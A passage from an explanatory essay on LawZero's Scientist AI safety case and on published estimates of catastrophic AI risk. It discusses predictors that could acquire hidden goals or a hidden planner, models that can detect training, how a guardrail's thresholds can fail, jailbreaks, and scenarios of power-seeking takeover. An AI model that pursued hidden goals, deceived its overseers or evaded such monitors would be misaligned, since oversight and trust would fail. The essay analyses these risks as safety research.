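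People would also have to act on the predictor's answers. Another commenter on Bengio's interview imagined a slightly superhuman Scientist AI that gives a safety plan an 88.5 per cent chance of failing. A few people would ask about the plan, hear the answer and stop. Many would never ask about it and would instead request instructions for building superintelligence. Others would hear the answer and go ahead anyway, so that the reckless group did not build superintelligence first. The commenter thought Bengio would share this concern, and Bengio does call for international agreements alongside the technical work.

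## What does a safety case for a goalless predictor cover?

The most developed safety case for a goalless predictor is for Scientist AI, a design by Bengio and colleagues that LawZero is now developing. It covers one danger, that training gives the predictor hidden goals which it then pursues by misleading people. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes the aim as a highly intelligent system with little goal-directedness and few ways to act. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published by Bengio's team in July 2026, argues formally that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain conditions hold. Nobody has tested those conditions on a trained system, and the argument doesn't cover many of the other hazards of capable AI.

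### Learning from claims without repeating them

A language model learns to continue human text, so if most documents state that a drug works, the model will tend to repeat that claim. It may also pick up drives that people express in writing, such as the wish to stay alive. Bengio's team hopes to prevent both by changing how the training data present each claim.

Software first labels every record, marking most text as a "communication act", such as "a company report stated in 2024 that the drug halves deaths". That record is true even if the drug does nothing. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. The predictor then learns to explain the records. Whenever somebody claims X, it must consider whether X is true, alongside other possible explanations such as the company's wish to sell the drug. Users can then ask about X itself rather than what people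 say about it.

The target of training is a Bayesian posterior. A prior gives each possible account of the world a starting probability, higher for simpler ones, and Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards those that explain the data. Suppose the drug starts with a 20 per cent chance of working, and the company would publish its claim 90 per cent of the time if the drug works and 60 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Once the claim is published, the chance that the drug works is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or about 27 per cent. The claim is weak evidence because the company would probably have published it even if the drug didn't work.

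For harder questions, a component of Scientist AI called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, much like the steps of a proof. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages over several sets of statements. The system may therefore evaluate many explanations at runtime, but it does not rank them by the effects its answer would have.

The labels might not work as intended, because a network could learn to read "X is true" as "well-informed people say X". The team replies that a single fact about a drug can explain trial data, doctors' remarks and sales figures, so the network should be able to explain the data more compactly by treating the claim as a fact. This is plausible for drugs, where measurements exist, but less so for what people want or intend, where nearly all the evidence is what somebody said. The team presents it as an assumption that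 needs testing. The paper also lists requirements for the labelling software but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

### What consequence-invariance rules out

Training may use only the prior and a fixed dataset. Developers may not reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, or choose between saved versions based on how accurate their published forecasts were. The company that tested two predictors on 1,000 banks each and kept the one with the lower error would have broken this rule. The results of published forecasts can enter a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

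The rule also forbids training on users' approval, which LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* blames for sycophancy.

The team also defines consequence-invariance mathematically. If a rearrangement of future events leaves the past unchanged and is equally likely under the prior, training must treat a predictor and its rearranged counterpart the same way.

In a simplified version of the paper's example, a number starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast can set the chance of a move to the right anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent. A predictor with a hidden goal of reaching 5 would push right from below 5 and left from above it. The mirror-image predictor would steer towards −5. Since the prior is symmetric between left and right, a consequence-invariant predictor cannot favour either target. But it could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

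The definition therefore excludes some goals and permits others. Its protection against a real harm depends on how many such mirror images the harm has, and the team calls this a critical caveat that it does not analyse. An AI system's escape from human control, for example, has no obvious mirror image. For harms like that, protection has to come from the simpler rule that developers never reward effects.

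### How the guardrail decides

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more. If an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, the log-odds would rise by 1.6, so a guardrail with α = 1 would withhold it.

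The rule measures relative changes. Doubling the odds raises the log-odds by 0.69, whether the risk rises from one in a billion to two in a billion or from 10 to 18 per cent. With α = 1, the guardrail would release the answer in either case, although most people would object in the second. Designers would therefore need different thresholds for different harms. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that society should decide how much risk to accept for each kind of harm.

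Small risks can also add up. Suppose each of 1,000 answers adds 0.01 to the log-odds of the same harm. The guardrail would release them all, but if the effects add together, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2 per cent. The team therefore has to assume separately that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable even with a perfect predictor. The team also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which would be wrong for a system that warns of epidemics.

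### The bound in words and numbers

Bengio's team calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail, rather than a system that never answers, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit over the whole period of use. The argument has four steps.

1. Sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior.
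2. Find the share of dangerous predictors in each band among randomly initialised networks, before any training. R_shell is the largest of these shares.
3. Allow for the possibility that training happens to favour dangerous predictors within a band. C_bad is the most that training can multiply their share, in any band and at any stage.
4. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. Every predictor belongs to some band, so the same limit applies to the overall chance that training produces a dangerous one.

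In symbols, P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell. With invented values of 10⁻¹² for R_shell and 10⁶ for C_bad, the probability is at most 10⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. If C_bad were 10¹² instead, the theorem would give a limit of 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

The proof takes only a few lines, so the safety case depends almost entirely on whether the two quantities are small. The team says that neither can be computed directly in practice. Testers could sample predictors instead, but if they examined 1,000 random ones from one band and found none dangerous, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the dangerous share was below about 0.3 per cent. To confirm a share below 10⁻¹² with the same confidence, they would have to examine about three trillion. They could refute the claim, though, by finding many dangerous predictors in one band.

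The bands with low loss matter most, but they are the hardest to sample because a random network almost never predicts well. Bengio asked in the interview what evil could come from a randomly initialised network, and answered "Not much". That is true of a typical random network, which encodes no knowledge. But the bound also needs dangerous predictors to be rare among good predictors, as the paper acknowledges, and the harmlessness of typical random networks is little evidence of that.

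### Does serious harm require many separate errors?

The main reason to expect R_shell to be small is that the harms in question require many wrong answers that fit together. In the paper's example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. This might require the predictor to misjudge 100 critical replies per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 errors would be only 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

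An appendix makes a similar argument with geometry. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose 10,000 of a million questions matter to some harm. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, about 1 per cent of its squared length will lie in those 10,000 dimensions. If the harm requires at least 2 per cent, the chance of that is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

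These numbers are this tiny only if errors are independent, and the errors of a single network often share a cause. Suppose that one predictor in 10,000 has a general blind spot for slow psychological harm, which makes it misjudge each critical reply with probability 99.99 per cent. Such a predictor would misjudge all 10,000 critical replies about 37 per cent of the time. About one predictor in 27,000 would then be dangerous, and a C_bad of 27,000 would make the bound useless.

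The theorem does not assume independence, and the team replies that training must give real weight to questions about harm, so a broad blind spot should increase the loss. If the predictor is uncertain about harm, its output should also reflect that, which makes the guardrail more cautious. But the team warns that the geometric argument can fail if harmful errors lie in "flat" directions, where predictors can differ greatly with little change in loss. A blind spot for a rare kind of harm could be such a case, because few training questions would expose it.

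*AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding partly independent controls around the predictor. In its example, an agentic scaffold proposes installing a software patch, and the system compares the predicted risks with fixed limits before allowing it. Independent checks would be most useful against a blind spot that they don't share.

The argument does not apply to harms that a single error can cause. If the guardrail wrongly approved the fusion generator even once, the plans would be online permanently.

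### Could a planner hide inside the predictor?

Scientist AI has to predict people and companies that make plans, so its network probably needs some way to represent planning. The same mechanism could end up determining the predictor's answers, which would be a case of the unintended search that Hubinger and colleagues warned about.

The team replies that the bound applies whatever causes the errors. A hidden planner could do harm only by giving wrong answers, and any network that gives a harmful pattern of wrong answers already counts as dangerous. Training pushes the predictor towards the posterior, and a network that matched it exactly would make no such errors. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long scheme harder to carry out.

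This reply is correct about what the bound counts, but it doesn't show that the count is low. A planner could produce thousands of consistent errors from one mechanism. It might not need memory, since the same network answers every question and could work out the same plan each time. If the features that make a network good at predicting planners also made a hidden planner more likely, training could accidentally favour dangerous networks, and C_bad would be large.

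The Explainer's statements are in ordinary language and affect the final answer, so an auditor could also check them for signs of a strategic actor. An invented explanation should conflict with the predictor's other probabilities, and training penalises such conflicts. The team admits that this only partly solves eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a network to report what it internally represents as true. Some of what a network represents may never appear in words.

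The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't use C_bad, for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With unlimited computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses the posterior. We can conclude little from this about a predictor trained with limited computing power.

### When two forecasts would both come true

Suppose a bank will fail if people expect it to, and forecasts of a 10 per cent and a 98 per cent chance of failure would each be accurate once published. Bengio's team has the system ask the predictor what would happen if it published a particular figure, which is a question with only one answer. Among the forecasts that would remain accurate, the scaffold then picks one using written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. It would publish 10 per cent if the designers had listed bank failures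 as a harm. If no forecast would remain accurate, it can publish one that comes close.

This is better than having the bank's survival depend on the starting point of training. It also means the complete system compares outputs by their predicted effects while it runs, which is a small consequentialist search, though in code that people can read.

The criteria may not settle every case. In an example Bengio gave in the interview, voters trust the AI so much that whichever candidate it names will win. Either forecast would be accurate, and neither candidate's victory would necessarily count as a harm, so whoever wrote the tie-breaking rule would in effect choose the winner. Withholding the forecast seems to be the only acceptable rule in that case.

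### What the safety case leaves out

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, says the argument rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". The table matches the main exclusions to hazards from earlier sections.

| Outside the argument | Related hazards | What the design might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Help with biological weapons; leaders who use AI to seize power | Refuse dangerous questions, unless whoever runs the system removes the guardrail |
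| Honest mistakes from too little data or computing power | Medical models that learn from misleading records; dangerous uses that nobody foresaw | Withhold answers when the predictor is unsure about harm |
| Adversarial queries | Jailbreaks, including repeated attempts at the same request | Treat a command hidden in a document as something somebody wrote |
| Agentic scaffolds | The recruitment program that chose the misleading consent form | Check each action with the guardrail, though this needs its own safety case |
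| Several interacting predictors | Oracles whose forecasts of one market affect each other's results | Nothing yet, as the team leaves this to later work |

The guardrail could help with some of these even though the theorem doesn't cover them. For example, it might have stopped the fusion design if the guardrail's designers had included weapons among the harms and the predictor had learned enough physics.

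Misuse is probably the most important hazard that the safety case doesn't cover. The safety case addresses loss of control, but in the interview Bengio said that a small group using AI to gain lasting power over everyone else is probably more likely, because he now sees a way to avoid loss of control. He also pointed out that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail.

The argument also doesn't cover slow institutional failures, though the team doesn't list them. The guardrail would withhold advice on the hospital company's discharge rules only if the designers had specified harm to discharged patients and the predictor connected that harm to its answer.

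*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the proposal neglects the consequences of success and would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 design avoids that difficulty by requiring the predictor to forecast the effects of its own published answers. The broader objection is stronger, particularly once somebody builds an agent from the predictor, because the theorem then no longer applies.

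### No experiments on a trained predictor yet

As of 25 November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no experiment on a trained Scientist AI predictor. The page's one experimental paper predates the safety case and concerns ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during one sentence, and the models could identify which sentence was affected, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of these disturbances in training, so a model might be able to use it to tell that it is being trained. This matters for any system that might behave differently after training, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI works.

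The larger tests are still to come. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Besides retraining existing models, Bengio wants to train small ones, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch.

The safety paper suggests more specific tests. Researchers could check whether a predictor gives a claim and its paraphrases or translations the same probability, and whether it distinguishes "X" from "somebody said X". They could also compare predictors with similar loss to see whether any information available to the training algorithm identifies the dangerous ones. If so, C_bad could be large.

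Bengio expects that the mathematics will probably not apply to the first rough version, because that version won't meet all the conditions. The theorem would therefore not cover the first guardrail that companies could use. They would have to judge it like any other monitor, by how many harmful actions it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks.

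## How much of the published risk estimates depends on AI that plans?

The best-known estimates depend almost entirely on AI that plans, because they were made to assess the danger from planning systems. They cannot show how much risk would remain without such systems. A few surveys and models divide the risk among several routes. In two of them, between about a third and a half of existential risk from AI comes from people who misuse it, fight wars with it or otherwise cause a disaster while still controlling it. Neither distinguishes AI that searches when it runs from AI that doesn't, so the share of the risk that depends on search is still a guess.

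### An estimate about planners only

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. It considers only AI systems that combine advanced capability, planning towards objectives and strategic awareness. Carlsmith gives a probability for each of six premises, assuming that the earlier premises are true. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he later compared his figures with those of superforecasters, who are people with strong records of predicting events.

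| Premise | Report, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
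| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build these systems and have trouble making them safe, but much less likely that the trouble would end in disaster. They gave the argument as a whole 1 per cent, five times the product of their separate answers. Carlsmith's figure is also unstable. With low and high inputs he got about 1 to 40 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised his central estimate to over 10 per cent. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote in 2025 of a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys humanity's future. That statement has no end date and isn't limited to power-seeking, so it doesn't replace the earlier estimate.

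If nobody built systems that plan, Carlsmith's fourth premise could not come true, and his estimate would be zero by definition. He deliberately left out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, so a zero estimate would not be evidence about the risk of those.

He does give a reason to worry less about systems that don't seek power. They can do only as much harm as their existing power allows, and they won't resist when people try to stop them, so he finds it hard to see why people would fail to contain the problem in time. This is a good argument about malfunctions, but it is much weaker when a person is using the system to cause harm, because that person can hide what is happening and fight back.

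If an imperfect ban cut the second of the six premises' probabilities from 80 to 20 per cent and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 5.1 to 1.3 per cent. But the developers who still built planners would be those willing to break the ban, and they might be less careful than average. If the fourth probability rose from 65 to 90 per cent as a result, the total would be 1.8 per cent.

### What Carlsmith counts as planning

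His estimate would not fall quite to zero without runtime search, because what he calls agentic planning is broader and requires no particular algorithm. A system qualifies if we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it uses a model of the world to choose actions for their results. An amortised policy could qualify if it had learned to behave like a planner, even though it compared no outcomes while running. A system that only answers questions could also qualify, as could a group of systems that don't plan individually, such as a predictor inside a scaffold.

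The definition excludes a language model that writes a business plan because somebody asked for one, unless the model chose the plan to advance an objective of its own. Carlsmith wasn't sure whether the definition covers AlphaStar, which carries out long, flexible strategies in the computer game StarCraft, because it was unclear whether anything inside the program represented the long-term results of its moves.

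Carlsmith doesn't estimate how much of his original 5% risk comes from systems that act like planners without searching. If it were a fifth, for example, a perfect ban on runtime search would leave a risk of about one percentage point. The fraction depends on how well a network can learn to pursue a goal through situations that its training didn't cover, and the chess and Go results provide little evidence about that.

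### If capability and goals cannot be separated

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *The Problem*, which says that the institute's research leaders would put the chance of human extinction at over 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. It argues that AI will not stop at human level, that superintelligent AI will very probably be goal-oriented, and that current methods will give it the wrong goals, which makes people obstacles to those goals.

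MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour by its effects, as behaviour that persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome. Its example is the chess engine Stockfish, which changes its tactics whenever an opponent blocks them but keeps playing towards a win. Stockfish searches, but the definition would also cover an equally persistent amortised policy.

MIRI also holds that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. If so, a superintelligence without goals is impossible. Removing the goals would also remove most of the capability, and the 90 per cent estimate would no longer apply. The dangers of weaker systems would remain, and MIRI gives no estimate for those.

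MIRI's evidence for this link is that ChatGPT seemed to have few goals and was bad at long projects, while OpenAI's later model o1 planned more and was more tenacious. Agents released since fit the pattern. But their developers trained them to complete long tasks by acting, so the pattern doesn't show that every other design would fail. A reader who expects a system that doesn't search over outcomes to become extremely capable can't use MIRI's risk estimate to judge how dangerous or safe that system would be.

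### Estimates that divide the risk

In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance, just over half of those invited, answered a survey about how an AI catastrophe might happen. They were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. In three of the scenarios, AI systems pursue goals that people don't share. The remaining two were a war that AI made possible or made worse, and deliberate misuse of AI.

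On average, researchers gave each of the five scenarios between 15 and 18 per cent and "other" 25 per cent, so war and misuse together received roughly a third. The typical researcher gave the three scenarios about AI goals a combined 50 per cent.

The researchers behind these averages disagreed strongly. Every scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one of them, and their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey also had no question about what kind of AI would be involved. A war could start because advisers trusted a bad forecast or because autonomous weapons planned their own attacks, and only the first could happen without search.

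A closer match to the question is *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an essay contest. It assumes that somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and reaches its answer in four steps:

1. It takes the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity from the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters there gave a 38 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 46 per cent chance that AI would be the cause, which multiply to 17 per cent. Dividing by a 65 per cent chance of AGI gives 26 per cent.
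2. It sorts these catastrophes into 16 kinds of world, according to whether competition is intense, progress is fast, one system leads and the AI is misaligned.
3. For each kind, it guesses how often the cause would be losing control of the AI.
4. It then guesses how often humanity would never recover.

The result is a 5.7 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control and a 6.0 per cent chance through other routes. The two risks are about equal because the other routes are nearly twice as likely to cause a catastrophe, but the chance that humanity then fails to recover is only 36 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for loss of control. This fits the common view that people can recover more easily from misuse than from an AI takeover.

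The near-tie is fragile because the essay uses single guesses without ranges, and its first step assumes that AI causes no catastrophe in worlds without AGI by 2070. More importantly, AI that stays under control may still plan. A general could use an obedient AI agent to run a war, and the result would count towards the essay's 6.0 per cent. Without runtime search, the general would have a weaker tool, so the remaining risk might be below 6.0 per cent.

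#### What surveys from 2026 add

In February 2026, 59 people who had signed up for a meeting on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Forty-three of them wanted their field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power. The group slightly favoured putting fewer resources into preventing takeovers by misaligned AI. These preferences reflect where respondents thought extra effort would help most, and they could have thought human takeovers were more neglected than AI takeovers without thinking them more likely.

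The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate estimates for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2 per cent if it is slow. AI in the slow scenario is only a capable assistant to human workers, but the 2 per cent can't be read as the risk from AI that doesn't plan. An assistant can also be an agent, and the scenario describes only the years to 2030, so AI that plans could arrive at any time in the following 70 years.

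The same experts gave a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. AI can introduce an error without planning, so a ban on search would probably leave much of the risk at this lower level of harm.

The largest survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has the most categories and the most overlap between them. Its 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk over five years and gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies take no new measures. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the five most severe as dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false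 information. AI systems with unintended goals were among the 24 risks but not among the five most severe.

The categories overlap too much for this to support the strong claim that search matters less than capability. A person or an AI system could use the same dangerous capability, and competition might lead to either. The overlap also prevents anyone from adding up the figures. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 85 per cent, but it would be only 10 per cent if all 18 described the same disaster.

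### Forecasts of epidemics

Forecasts about biology come closest to measuring a danger that would remain without search, because they concern help that AI gives to people. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. An AI system that does not search over outcomes could in principle pass this written test.

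Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If they had meant the conditional forecast literally, they should have put the risk at 1.5 per cent from then on.

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not change their estimates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 forecasters for a project that began in August 2025. The forecasters' median for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The comparison is rough because these were different people and their question also covered outbreaks that cost over $1 trillion. Still, forecasters seem to overstate how much a single test result would change their minds.

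The forecasters then learned that AI had hardly helped novices in the Active Site laboratory trial, and their median fell to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues also asked what their estimate would be if a repeat of the trial found a 25 per cent success rate with AI and 5 per cent without. The median answer was 0.7 per cent. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker also faces other barriers.

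The forecasts behind these medians varied widely. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. The question also counted accidental leaks from laboratories, so some of the estimated risk doesn't come from misuse.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar figure by another method, a simple model that combines past cases with expert judgement. The model assumes that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which adds an expected 12,000 deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which is far from extinction.

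The experts put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if companies also kept their leading models on their own servers and protected them against jailbreaks, and governments required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Much of the risk from a system that does not search over outcomes may therefore depend on whether its developer lets people download it.

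### Why nobody can simply subtract the share due to search

Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe this century and that 60 per cent of this risk comes from runtime search. If the routes to catastrophe are independent, ruling out search leaves a risk of about 4 per cent. But people might regard AI without search as safe and release it more widely, with fewer safeguards. If that increased the remaining risk by half, the total would be about 6 per cent.

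In this example, ruling out search would reduce the total risk by 40 per cent, rather than by the full 60 per cent share. It would still be worthwhile, because the remaining risk would have to grow to two and a half times its original size to cancel the benefit.

Subtracting the takeover risk from the total also understates the other risks when the total is high, because only one catastrophe can come first. If AI takeover has a 90 per cent chance of ending humanity and misuse independently has a 20 per cent chance, the total is 92 per cent. Subtraction gives misuse only two percentage points, although its risk would be 20 per cent if takeover were prevented.

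We can work out the size of this effect if both routes stay in the same proportion over time. Let T be the total risk and s the share that comes through search. The chance of surviving every route is 1 − T, and independent routes multiply their chances of survival, so the risk without search is 1 − (1 − T)^(1 − s). With s at 60 per cent:

| Total risk | What subtraction leaves | What would really remain |
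|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 24% |
| 90% | 36% | 60% |

The correction is trivial for totals like Carlsmith's, but it matters for someone who shares MIRI's pessimism about takeover. They could assign misuse a small share of the total risk even if they thought misuse would be very dangerous in a world that had solved the takeover problem.

Some disasters need two causes at once. For example, an attacker might succeed only because an AI agent ran the laboratory equipment. A survey would probably count this as misuse, although it could not have happened in that way without search. If one of the four remaining points in the example were of this kind, three would be left. The contest essay does the reverse by counting a nuclear war as loss of control if a misaligned AI helped cause it, although rival states might have fought that war anyway.

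People would also adapt. An attacker who couldn't get an agent might hire a technician or write a scaffold. Defenders would adapt too, but they would lose agents that search, which can find flaws in software before criminals do. Whether these changes raise or lower the 4 per cent depends on whether attackers or defenders relied on search more, and none of the published estimates includes that comparison.

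### How far can anyone compare these numbers?

The estimates concern very different events, as the table shows.

| Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Human extinction if governments do not act | No date | Over 90% |
| Existential catastrophe with AI still under control, given AGI | By 2100 | 6.0% |
| AI-related deaths of over a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
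| Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | One year | 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI |
| Over a million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar harm | Five years | At least 10% for 18 kinds of risk |

A difference in period alone can reverse a comparison between two risk estimates. An annual risk of 1.5 per cent adds up to about 14 per cent over ten years, which is higher than Carlsmith's 5 per cent. Over the same ten years, even the original 0.3 per cent adds up to 3 per cent.

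The severity differs even more. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, or 8,000 times the threshold for the epidemic. In one earlier forecasting tournament, experts gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100, but only a 3 per cent chance that it would cause extinction. Misuse probably accounts for a larger share of the lesser disasters than of extinction, so someone who mixes estimates of the two could get almost any split between misuse and takeover.

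News reports can add to the confusion. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI with dangerous weapons capabilities or of harm on a scale that could kill millions. But in the study behind that figure, an outcome that cost $100 billion could count as catastrophic even if nobody died.

None of the samples is large or random. Carlsmith's figure is one person's judgement, and MIRI's comes from the leaders of one organisation. The 59 people in the February 2026 survey had mostly chosen careers in reducing existential risk, so they were likely to think the risk was high. Carlsmith admits to a similar bias, since the people he discusses the subject with most are heavily selected for worrying about it.

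Bigger and more neutral panels would be of limited help, because expertise has not made forecasters reliable here. Virologists expected 40 per cent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in the Active Site trial, and 5 per cent did. The biology experts instead underestimated the models, and most expected progress on the virology test to take years longer than it did.

A survey could at least ask each forecaster for two estimates of the chance of a given disaster by a given date, one for AI systems that use runtime search and one for equally capable systems that do not. It would also need to ask how widely they expect companies to release each kind of system, since changing that assumption alone raised the estimate from 4 to 6 per cent in the invented example.
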